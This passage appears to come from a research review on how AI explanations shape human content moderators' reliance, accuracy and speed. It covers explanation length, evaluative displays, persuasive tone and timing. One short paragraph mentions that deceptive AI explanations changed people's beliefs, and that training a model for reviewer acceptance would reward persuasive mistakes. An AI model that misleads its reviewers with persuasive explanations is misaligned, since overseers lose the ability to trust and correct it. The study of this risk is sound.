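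People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher rating 57% of the time without explanations and 54% of the time with long ones, a difference too small to mean much. Guessing would give 50%. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

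Brief statements of the AI's uncertainty were more informative. People's confidence fell when an answer began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their answers to the exam questions did not improve, though, because they seldom knew enough to correct the AI. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

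That lack of knowledge limits how far the result applies to content moderation. Someone who knows no physics can't check a paragraph about colliding carts, so they have little besides its length to judge it by. A reviewer can check at least some of the AI's explanation against the post on the screen. Extra length is probably most harmful when the explanation depends on things the reviewer can't see or doesn't know, such as slang from another country.

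Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked directly for the best length for an AI's answers. They asked 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, to judge an AI's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven of them were wrong. People correctly rejected 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. They correctly accepted 72% of the short right answers, 81% of the medium ones and 80% of the long ones.

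Seven wrong answers divided among three lengths are too few to show that medium length is best. Each question also had only one answer, so the medium group may have contained the most obvious mistakes. The number of errors people missed at the other two lengths is more informative. The researchers planted each error by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning unchanged, so anyone who followed the reasoning could have seen that the conclusion did not fit.

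Reviewers can also have trouble when the material under review is long. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer decided quickly but relied too much on the explanation, and there was some evidence that long answers increased this over-reliance. People who saw only the most relevant passages worked faster than those who saw the full document and did about as well. For a reviewer checking a long chatbot reply, a quoted passage for each doubtful claim may therefore be safer than a long commentary on the whole reply.

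The best length may also depend on what the reviewer should do next. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) ran two experiments, each with 54 people, who gathered facts about two options before choosing one. Some could ask an AI to summarise their notes. Summaries of the main point were associated with more efficient use of the evidence, and summaries that kept the details with a longer search. If that carries over to moderation, detailed summaries would suit appeals better than routine posts.

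### More factors and more of the model's workings

The worry that explanations can overload people owes much to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, crowd workers estimated what flats in New York had sold for, with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same facts about each flat, and the model's predictions were almost always the same too. The researchers varied whether the model used two of those facts or eight, and whether people could see its formula.

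People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-factor model with its formula hidden. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. In one test case, the model priced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this figure in the formula corrected the price less than people who could not see the formula.

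The most likely reason is that the formula drew their attention away from the flat. In the last experiment, some people saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared. People also corrected the model better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first. On ordinary flats, people did worst when the model used eight factors and they could see its formula, although the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data.

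For moderation, this suggests that an explanation should focus on what is odd about the post. In the pigeon case, the odd thing is that the author may be insulting their own town. Reading a list of the model's signals and their weights could take up the time a reviewer needs to notice this.

Two other early studies measured the effects of complexity more directly. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people tried to work out what simple models would predict, and they made more mistakes as the number of calculations rose. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) asked people to check whether an output was consistent with an explanation, and every increase in complexity made them slower and less satisfied. Both tasks required people to follow the model's logic, which a content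 reviewer rarely needs to do. A reviewer has to find out whether the post breaks the rule, and the model may have reached the right answer through steps that nobody would want to read.

An influential study seems to point the other way. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper sheets explaining how the software had chosen them. The sheets varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the software) and completeness (how much of the software they described). People who received the soundest and most complete sheets understood the software best, and most of them trusted the explanations.

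Some explanation sheets oversimplified by reducing the choice of each song to a single feature. People who saw them found the task more mentally demanding and trusted the explanations least. One person was puzzled that loudness kept coming up and energy never did. The fullest account of how the software chose each song also had a drawback, because people who had it looked at the overview of the whole system only about half as often as those with the simplest version.

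The study had 17 people in four groups, so its findings are observations rather than measurements. It also had a different aim, to help people understand the software well enough to correct it. Participants had up to two hours for a handful of songs and did not have to catch wrong recommendations. A full account of how an AI works may therefore suit a training day or an audit better than a review queue.

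One of the study's findings does apply to the queue. Every participant at some point assumed the software used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. A reviewer could just as easily assume the AI had read the thread around a post. A short line such as "Checked: this post only" would correct that, and would be most useful where the missing context could change the decision.

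Kulesza and colleagues used "completeness" to mean describing all of the software, but for a reviewer it should mean covering the whole rule, including its exceptions.

### One verdict or several

A designer can also split the AI's recommendation into parts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 adverts were reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

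| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts added |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's advice when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode it when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| *When the separate verdicts agreed:* accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| *When they agreed:* overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| *When they disagreed:* accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| *When they disagreed:* overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

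The extra verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This happened only on adverts where the two verdicts agreed. Disagreement, which might have served as a warning, had no visible effect. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the adverts so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

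Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. By the break-even formula, separate verdicts would reduce accuracy if the AI were right on less than about 55% of items. At 60%, which is close to AI accuracy on the hard sentences in the DeepMind experiments, the expected gain is only half a point. Even at 75%, most of the benefit came from people overruling the AI less often. They would have been right more often if they had always followed it, since even the group that saw separate verdicts and explanations was right only 66.9% of the time.

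On a moderation screen, the equivalent would be a row of three ticks for text, image and account. Reviewers might treat these as three independent judgments, although one model produced them all. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining why, but they haven't tested this.

A verdict on the photograph only repeats the main question, but splitting a recommendation by the conditions of the rule, as the Snapchat tags did, gives the reviewer something new to check in each part.

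### When checking is worth the trouble

These results make more sense if reviewers weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who follow wrong advice are often making this kind of choice, though not always consciously. Put simply, people check when checking costs less than the loss they expect if they don't:

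c < q × d × L

Here c is the effort of checking, q is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, and L is the reviewer's loss from a missed mistake.

Suppose missing a mistake is as bad for a reviewer as losing five minutes, the reviewer thinks the AI is wrong on one post in 20, and checking would reveal 80% of mistakes. Checking is then worth up to 12 seconds (0.05 × 0.8 × 300), which is enough time to compare a three-second tag with the post but not to read a 150-word explanation, which takes more than half a minute. If the reviewer thought the AI was wrong on one post in four, checking would be worth up to a minute, and both the tag and the longer explanation would be worth checking.

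Thin and long explanations fail in different ways. A bare group name keeps d close to zero because it gives the reviewer almost no way to discover a mistake. Longer explanations raise c, and the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that they also lower q, since people took length as a sign that the AI was right. Matching verdicts seem to lower q in the same way.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 crowd workers. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. On easy and medium mazes, drawing the AI's route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, it reduced this over-reliance.

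The form of the explanation also mattered. Some people saw the same route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. They over-relied on the AI more than people who saw the route drawn, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to catch the error, but using them was too much work.

At the other extreme, the researchers coloured blue any part of the route that went through a wall. Nobody who saw this accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate may not be zero. A real AI also couldn't mark its errors this clearly, because an AI that could detect that its route went through a wall would have chosen another. The closest a moderation system can come is to mark what it has not established, such as whether the author belongs to the group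 in the joke.

People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. For reviewers, L depends on how the platform treats mistakes. If nobody audits their decisions, a wrongful removal may have no consequences for them, however much it harms the author. If they have a strict quota, time spent checking makes it harder to meet. A better explanation can't fully make up for a lack of audits or a strict quota.

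The account has limits. In the DeepMind experiments, people still over-relied on the AI when offered a bonus for accuracy, and the wording of an explanation can persuade even people who read it. Checking is also less certain in moderation than in a maze. Even a careful reviewer may miss the AI's mistake when judging whether somebody meant a remark as a joke.

### One explanation written three ways

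The pigeon post shows how these choices combine. Here is an explanation that is too thin:

> Target: people from Norfield.

This one is too complex:

> The text signal (0.81) reflects the phrase "like pigeons", which compares people from a particular place to an animal many people consider a nuisance, and the sentence about chips, which may imply greed. The image signal (0.34) reflects a crowded seafront, which may suggest a flock. The account signal (0.22) reflects few past violations and local ties. The humour estimate (0.58) lowered the combined score to 0.71, still above the threshold of 0.65, so the post probably breaks the rule against comparing people to animals because of where they come from.

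And this one is usable:

> "Like pigeons" compares people from Norfield to animals. The exception for jokes about one's own group may apply, because the author wrote "Norfield born and bred" in an earlier comment (open comment). It is unclear whether this post is a joke.

| What the reviewer has to settle | Too thin | Too complex | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post about people from a particular place? | Can check against the post | Can check against the post | Can check against the post |
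| Does it compare them to animals? | No help | Can check, once they find the phrase | Can check against the post |
| Is the author from Norfield? | No help | "Local affiliation", with nothing to open | Can check by opening the comment |
| Is the author joking? | No help | A score they have to take on trust | Theirs to decide, and the text makes that clear |

The complex version hints at the deciding fact with the words "local affiliation", but few reviewers would pause on them before reaching the verdict. Most of the other details are about the model, and no reviewer can check whether 0.34 is the right score for a photograph of a seafront. Any of this material that is useful to an auditor can go in an expandable section.

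The usable version leaves out the verdict because this is a hard case. If the AI had found no comment about Norfield, the second sentence could be "There is no sign in the author's last 200 comments of where they are from."

Nobody has tested these three versions against each other, and the usable one could still mislead. For example, the author might have written "Norfield born and bred" about somebody else, but a reviewer who opens the comment can see that in a few seconds. The complex version would hide the same mistake in an account signal of 0.22.

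## Arguing for one answer or setting out several

The usable explanation of the pigeon post gives a reason to remove it (the comparison with an animal) and a reason to keep it (the author's own link to Norfield). Most AI explanations are more one-sided and justify the decision the AI recommends. An evaluative display gives arguments for and against several decisions without preselecting one. In an experiment on reporting illegal posts, people coped much better with the AI's mistakes when they had an evaluative display rather than a single recommendation, but they took longer.

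For the pigeon post, the two designs might look like this:

| Design | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Remove. The post likens people from Norfield to pigeons, which breaks the rule against comparing people to animals." |
| Evaluative display | "Reason to remove: 'like pigeons' compares people from Norfield to animals, and 'the Norfield lot' sounds like an outsider talking. Reason to keep: the author wrote 'Norfield born and bred' in an earlier comment, so this may be a joke about their own group." |

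If the reviewer can only remove or keep a post, every argument against one decision is an argument for the other, so the display needs only two short lists of arguments, one for each decision. The display gets longer when the reviewer also has to choose which of several rules the post breaks.

### Why a recommendation might get in the way

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses two imaginary friends to argue for evaluative displays. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but this is weak evidence because the names make the expected answer obvious.

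Miller's main argument is that AI recommendations interrupt the way people make decisions. Research on experts suggests that they use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely answers, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation draws attention to the AI's answer, and the explanation supplies only the evidence that supports it. People may then fixate on that answer, and they get no help exploring the alternatives they thought of themselves. An evaluative tool can still narrow the options. In Miller's sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the AI reduces seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which of them to examine.

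In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people counter-evidence, but a weaker reason to hide the recommendation, because an AI could suggest an answer and also show the strongest evidence against it.

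Miller acknowledges that evaluative displays take more effort to use and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller intends them for fairly rare decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. By that standard, evaluative displays suit an appeal against an account suspension but not most of a reviewer's daily queue.

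### An experiment on reporting illegal posts

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested Miller's idea in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and anyone who reports a post must explain why they think it is illegal. The researchers built an imitation of Facebook's German reporting form and recruited 489 people in Germany through a crowd-work site, keeping 450 after exclusions. The participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers or lawyers.

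Each person saw 12 posts, ten of them harmless and two illegal. The illegal posts showed a banned symbol, incited a crime, stirred up hatred or offered drugs for sale. To report a post, people had to choose the legal provision it broke, write their reasons and recommend an action, such as removal.

One group of 150 had no AI help. A second group saw one highlighted provision with a short justification. The third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none highlighted. In both groups with AI, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

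| | Single recommendation | Evaluative display |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance, but the 4.7-point difference when it was right could easily be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, the break-even formula shows that the single recommendation is better only where the AI is right on more than about 86% of posts. If the smaller difference were really 13 points, which is consistent with the data, the break-even point would fall to about 68%.

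The researchers planted three kinds of error. A near miss was a closely related provision, an overbroad error was a related but more sweeping one, and an out-of-scope error had nothing to do with the post. The paper's text doesn't give accuracy for each kind, but its odds ratios imply roughly these figures:

| Kind of error | Example, for a post that stirs up hatred | Single recommendation | Evaluative display |
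|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Public incitement to crime | 23% | 76% |
| Overbroad | Defamation of religions | 44% | 78% |
| Out of scope | Forgery of data | 75% | 70% |

Near misses reduced accuracy the most, presumably because they were the most plausible errors. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw one as a single recommendation found the right provision. The evaluative display prevented almost all of this loss in accuracy. It didn't help with out-of-scope errors, which people could already recognise. Sekwenz and colleagues write that the display helped with every kind of error, but their odds ratios don't support this. Their separate analysis of how far people's answers were from the right provision also suggests no advantage for out-of-scope errors.

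Near misses matter most in moderation. A capable AI is unlikely to label the pigeon post as data forgery and much more likely to identify the right rule but miss the exception.

### What the unaided group would have told us

The paper's text and tables do not report how often the 150 people without AI chose the right provision. So we know the evaluative display was better than a single recommendation when the AI was wrong, but not whether either was better than no AI.

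When the AI made out-of-scope errors, people who saw its single, irrelevant recommendation still chose the right provision about 75% of the time. If they mostly ignored the recommendation, people without AI might have scored about the same. The single recommendation would then have raised accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 29 when the AI was wrong. The evaluative display would have raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and barely lowered it when the AI was wrong. That would closely resemble the DeepMind fact-checking result, in which evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But this is guesswork, and a published figure for the unaided group would settle it.

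Three features of the design also make the result harder to interpret:

- The evaluative display was not neutral. When the AI was wrong, its preferred provision came with stronger supporting arguments, and many of the other provisions had only minimal or placeholder text. People could probably tell which answer the AI favoured.
- The two displays differed in more than one way. The evaluative display added arguments about other provisions, but it also removed the highlight from the AI's choice. Removing the highlight may account for some of the benefit, and it would be much cheaper than writing the arguments.
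- Both illegal posts were versions of the same case. Somebody who had seen correct advice about the first could remember it when they reached the second, which probably raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes in both groups.

A platform therefore shouldn't expect the same 28-point difference with professional reviewers, who know their policy and see each case once, though none of this makes the difference likely to disappear.

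### Written reasons and removals

The evaluative display helped people choose a provision but didn't help them explain their choice. Two trained raters scored the written reasons on five-point scales for legal elements mentioned, proportionality, depth and overall quality. Scores did not differ reliably between the three groups on any of the four scales.

People without AI scored slightly lower than people with a single recommendation on all four scales, by 0.05 to 0.15 points, and differences that small could easily be chance. These results don't support the abstract's claim that single recommendations "can degrade" people's reasons compared with having no AI.

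Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that weighing alternatives helps people revise a choice but not construct an argument. The form may also have left little room for improvement, because it made everyone mark the legal elements and point to evidence in the post. To improve reviewers' statements of reasons, a platform would probably do better to point out what is missing, with prompts such as "You haven't said which group the post targets."

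The researchers also measured what they call over-removal, meaning that people chose a severe action such as removing the post or suspending the account. They measured it only where the AI had suggested an overbroad provision. With the evaluative display, 44 of 48 people (91.7%) chose a severe action, compared with 44 of 54 (81.5%) with the single recommendation. The researchers had predicted that the evaluative display would reduce over-removal, but the rate was higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

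This measure has little to do with wrongful removals, because all the posts in question were illegal and removing them may have been correct. The ten harmless posts would have made a better test, but the researchers excluded people who reported them. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading arguments for a violation makes people see violations that aren't there.

### Why other experiments disagree

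Two earlier experiments on evaluative displays reached opposite conclusions. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people classified houses as low, medium or high in price. They were more accurate when shown evidence for and against each possible answer than when shown either a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied on the AI less, although under-reliance rose slightly.

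*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) measured the accuracy of unaided participants, which is missing from the reporting experiment. Each of 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four strangers, such as their age and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the chance that each stranger earned more than the median. Kornowicz scored the estimates by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the person earned more, 0 if not) and averaging the results. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

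| What people saw | Average error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The version in the last row is closest to Miller's idea, because people chose which evidence to look at. It had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The differences in time were clearer, and all three groups with evidence were slower than people without AI.

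Kornowicz suggests that people engaged with the evidence only superficially. Of those who had to press a button to see it, 63% opened both sides every time. When they described how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the group with buttons. Some people may have let the AI's list replace their own thinking. People also had little to learn from the AI, since its error score was 0.178.

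The kind of evidence probably matters too. In this experiment, the evidence showed which of the 20 facts already on the screen had pushed the model's estimate up or down, but nobody could check whether the model had weighted them sensibly. In the reporting experiment, people could check an argument such as "this post calls for violence" against the post itself. If that explains the difference, each argument in a moderation display should point to a phrase, a comment or a line of policy that the reviewer can check.

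### How wording changes reliance

A platform that keeps a single recommendation still has to decide how to write the justification. Language models can make almost any decision sound reasonable, and readers may be influenced by how the justification is written as well as by the facts.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 crowd workers. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

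Explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not measurably change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis found that explanations increased people's willingness to follow wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. This finding needs repeating, but it would explain why accuracy did not measurably change. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it in 5 more cases out of every 100, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain. If the AI were right half the time, accuracy would not change at all.

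Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggeration. They also slowed people down, and this delay was not just reading time, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared. A platform that instructs its model to avoid persuasive language will therefore get a less irritating explanation, but it may still influence the reviewer's judgement.

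Tone can also affect decisions when the content stays the same. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, asked crowd workers to make the same judgments three times. They first had no explanation, then a neutral one, and finally the same content in another tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. (A comparison group saw a neutral tone again.)

| Task | People | Effect of tone |
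|---|---|---|
| Saying how much they wanted to see a film | 292 | No clear overall effect, but it varied with age |
| Giving an opinion on a disputed question, such as whether schools should require uniforms | 338 | Changed people's answers overall |
| Predicting whether a defendant would reoffend | 215 | Varied with the person's characteristics |

The disputed questions are the closest to a hard moderation case, because both require judgement. But they have no correct answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether tone makes people more or less accurate. Tone also affected people differently in the film task, where older people grew keener when it was formal and less keen when it was romantic. If something similar happens in moderation, two reviewers could reach different decisions about the same post because the explanation's wording affected them differently. A fixed template would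 at least stop the tone from changing at random between posts, for example from "this clearly breaks the rule" to "this appears to break the rule" when the evidence is equally strong.

Expertise may protect people less from wrong AI suggestions that come as written reasoning than from those that come as a label alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers judged tutoring decisions, and wrong suggestions led to mistakes whether they came as a label, written reasoning or highlights. With only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. With written reasoning and no highlights, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This is a reason to test free text on professional reviewers before assuming that they will see through it, though it doesn't prove that expertise stopped helping.

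### Convincing explanations of wrong decisions

Researchers knew about the danger of fluent but mistaken explanations well before today's models. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it was not. In one tweet, the writer told a critic to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3's case for calling this hateful was that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology". The argument sounds serious, but it is wrong because the tweet treats Nazis as the more urgent problem.

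The researchers recruited 2,400 US crowd workers, who rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings with the shorter explanations.

| | No explanation | Argument that it is hateful | Argument that it is not | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Tweets labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

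A wrong explanation moved the average rating by about 0.4 or 0.5 points in the wrong direction. Showing both arguments left the average almost exactly the same as with no explanation.

How persuasive people found an explanation was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. For the harmless tweets, people rated the wrong argument as more persuasive than the right one (3.37 against 3.03 out of 5). They rated the wrong argument for the hateful tweets at only 2.33, but it still made those tweets seem less hateful.

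Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This figure is probably too high. Three people rated each tweet without an explanation, and three different people rated it with one. The researchers counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict changed. Half of the tweets had split the original annotators, and on disputed tweets two groups of three will often disagree even when nobody has seen an explanation. A second group without explanations would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of the explanations' effect.

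In a 2023 fact-checking experiment, Si and colleagues asked people why they had believed ChatGPT's explanations. Many said the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia. They said this even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the AI. Quotations therefore don't protect against errors if reviewers treat them as a sign of quality instead of checking whether they support the conclusion.

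Deliberate deception is another risk. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A moderation model has no obvious reason to deceive its reviewers, but if a developer trains it to write explanations that reviewers accept, the training will reward persuasive mistakes as well as good reasons.

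### What two-sided arguments can and can't fix

Si and colleagues tried a similar remedy in fact-checking. They showed people two paragraphs written by ChatGPT, one arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false. This reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary explanation, but people were no more accurate than those who read passages from Wikipedia. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

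These early results suggest that opposing arguments mainly cancel each other out. Showing both is useful if the reviewer would otherwise see only a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, but less useful if they would otherwise see no explanation, since they read two arguments and end up where they started. An evaluative display can do better only if the arguments help the reviewer see which side is stronger, for instance because one is based on a comment they can open and the other on speculation about the author's motives.

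Two arguments can also omit the same fact. If the AI never found the comment "Norfield born and bred", it might defend the pigeon post only as harmless seaside humour. The reviewer would see a balanced debate without the fact that decides the case. Like an evidence-only display, an evaluative one should show what the AI has searched.

Reviewers may also read only half of a two-sided display. The longest pairs of arguments in the GPT-3 experiment averaged 173 words, and the argument that the tweet was hateful came first. Of the 300 people who saw these pairs, 69 did not scroll to the end. When the researchers removed these 69 people's ratings, fewer verdicts differed from those that people had reached without explanations. This may be because careful readers are more consistent, but somebody who stops halfway has in effect seen a one-sided explanation, so both sides should fit on the screen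 together.

### Doubt about clear cases

Critics of evaluative displays can point out that not every post has two sides. A language model will usually produce an argument if asked for one, however weak the case. The fact-checking experiment included the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against the claim counted proposed missions as visits and cited the 14 known moons as proof that there were not more than 13.

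A reviewer would see through the point about the moons but would still spend time reading it, and a subtler argument could make them doubt a correct decision. Suppose somebody posts "10,000 followers for £5, message me" fifty times in an hour. An AI that has to fill both columns might suggest that the poster is sharing a useful offer with different communities. The reviewer gains nothing from considering this. Two-sided displays may sometimes create unnecessary doubt, which would be consistent with the slightly lower accuracy with the evaluative display when the AI was right, and with the small rise in under-reliance that Le and colleagues found. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

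The cost in time is easier to estimate. The evaluative display in the reporting experiment added 32 seconds to the median decision, or about 53 minutes per 100 posts. If the same accuracy figures and delay applied to other queues, the trade-off would look like this:

| Share of posts on which the AI is right | Change in correct decisions per 100 posts | Extra time per additional correct decision |
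|---|---|---|
| 60% | +8.4 | About 6 minutes |
| 75% | +3.5 | About 15 minutes |
| 90% | −1.4 | No gain to pay for |

Six minutes may be reasonable to spend on avoiding a wrongful account suspension. Fifteen minutes is a lot for an ordinary post, and at 90% the platform would spend that time and get worse decisions. This supports the usual reply to the objection, which is to reserve evaluative displays for contested cases. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend this themselves, and it matches Miller's original intention. This approach depends on the platform being able to tell which cases are contested, and a near miss that the AI classifies with confidence could be treated as a clear case.

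The AI could also leave a column empty, with a note such as "No good reason to keep this post found". Reviewers can read that in a second, and the AI doesn't have to invent a defence of spam. But reviewers will reasonably treat an empty column as a recommendation, so it could mislead them in the same way when the AI has overlooked something. The designer would have to measure how often that happens, as with any other recommendation.

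Even for contested posts, the display would have to be far shorter than the ones in these experiments. People in the reporting experiment spent more than three minutes on each decision, while the Snapchat moderators averaged about 18 seconds per post. The long debate display in the DeepMind experiments did not improve accuracy. One checkable reason on each side, as in the pigeon example, is closer to what a reviewer has time to read, but nobody has tested a display that brief on professional reviewers.

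## Choosing when the explanation appears and for which cases

Even a one-line reason can affect reviewers differently depending on when they read it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If "Remove" appears above the pigeon post, the reviewer starts from removal and needs a reason to decide otherwise. Making reviewers think before they see the AI's answer weakens anchoring, but it makes them less likely to use good advice. The timing also determines what a platform can later learn from its logs.

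| When the AI's output appears | What happens on the screen | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the post | The reviewer reads the AI's account, then opens the post | The final decision, and the time spent on the post itself |
| Beside the post | Both appear together | The final decision and the total time |
| After a first judgment | The reviewer chooses "remove" or "keep", sees the AI's output and may change the choice | Both decisions, and so whether the reviewer switched after seeing the AI's output |
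| On request | A button opens the AI's output | Which posts made the reviewer ask for help |
| Only for some posts | The system decides which posts get an explanation | Decisions with and without explanations, but on posts of different difficulty |

Asking reviewers for a judgment before they see the AI's advice leaves the fullest record. Tsuchiya and Baba also had people rate their confidence before and after the advice. On a moderation screen, these ratings would show when the AI makes a reviewer more confident without changing the decision.

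### Before the post or beside it

An experiment on online shopping shows how much order can matter. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 US crowd workers viewed four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog lead. After the product description, they saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews first, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage.

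Based on the paper's coefficients, the AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

On a moderation screen, the post is like the customer reviews, and the AI's explanation is like the summary. Reading the post after the explanation could therefore correct a bad first impression, but only if the reviewer reads it properly, which someone with seconds per post may not do. The comparison is loose because products have no correct rating, so the experiment measured influence and not accuracy. The researchers had also edited the summaries to be entirely positive or entirely negative, and real summaries are usually more measured.

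People often failed to notice how much the summary influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases.

Putting the AI's output beside the post lets the reviewer start with either and can save time, but people in a hurry may save that time by checking less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation with the puzzle, and others saw them only after giving an answer. People under time pressure were quickest when the advice came with the puzzle, but they also over-relied on it more. The researchers did not find this pattern among people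 without time pressure.

In another experiment, with 159 people, the researchers switched the time pressure on and off. People who had worked under pressure behaved much the same after it ended. A platform that tests a display on unhurried volunteers may therefore underestimate over-reliance among reviewers with a quota. Relaxing the quota for a few hard posts may also not change reviewers' habits.

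### After a first judgment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, meaning steps that make people think before they see or accept advice. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to press a button to see the suggestion and explanation. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed the AI as processing the image.

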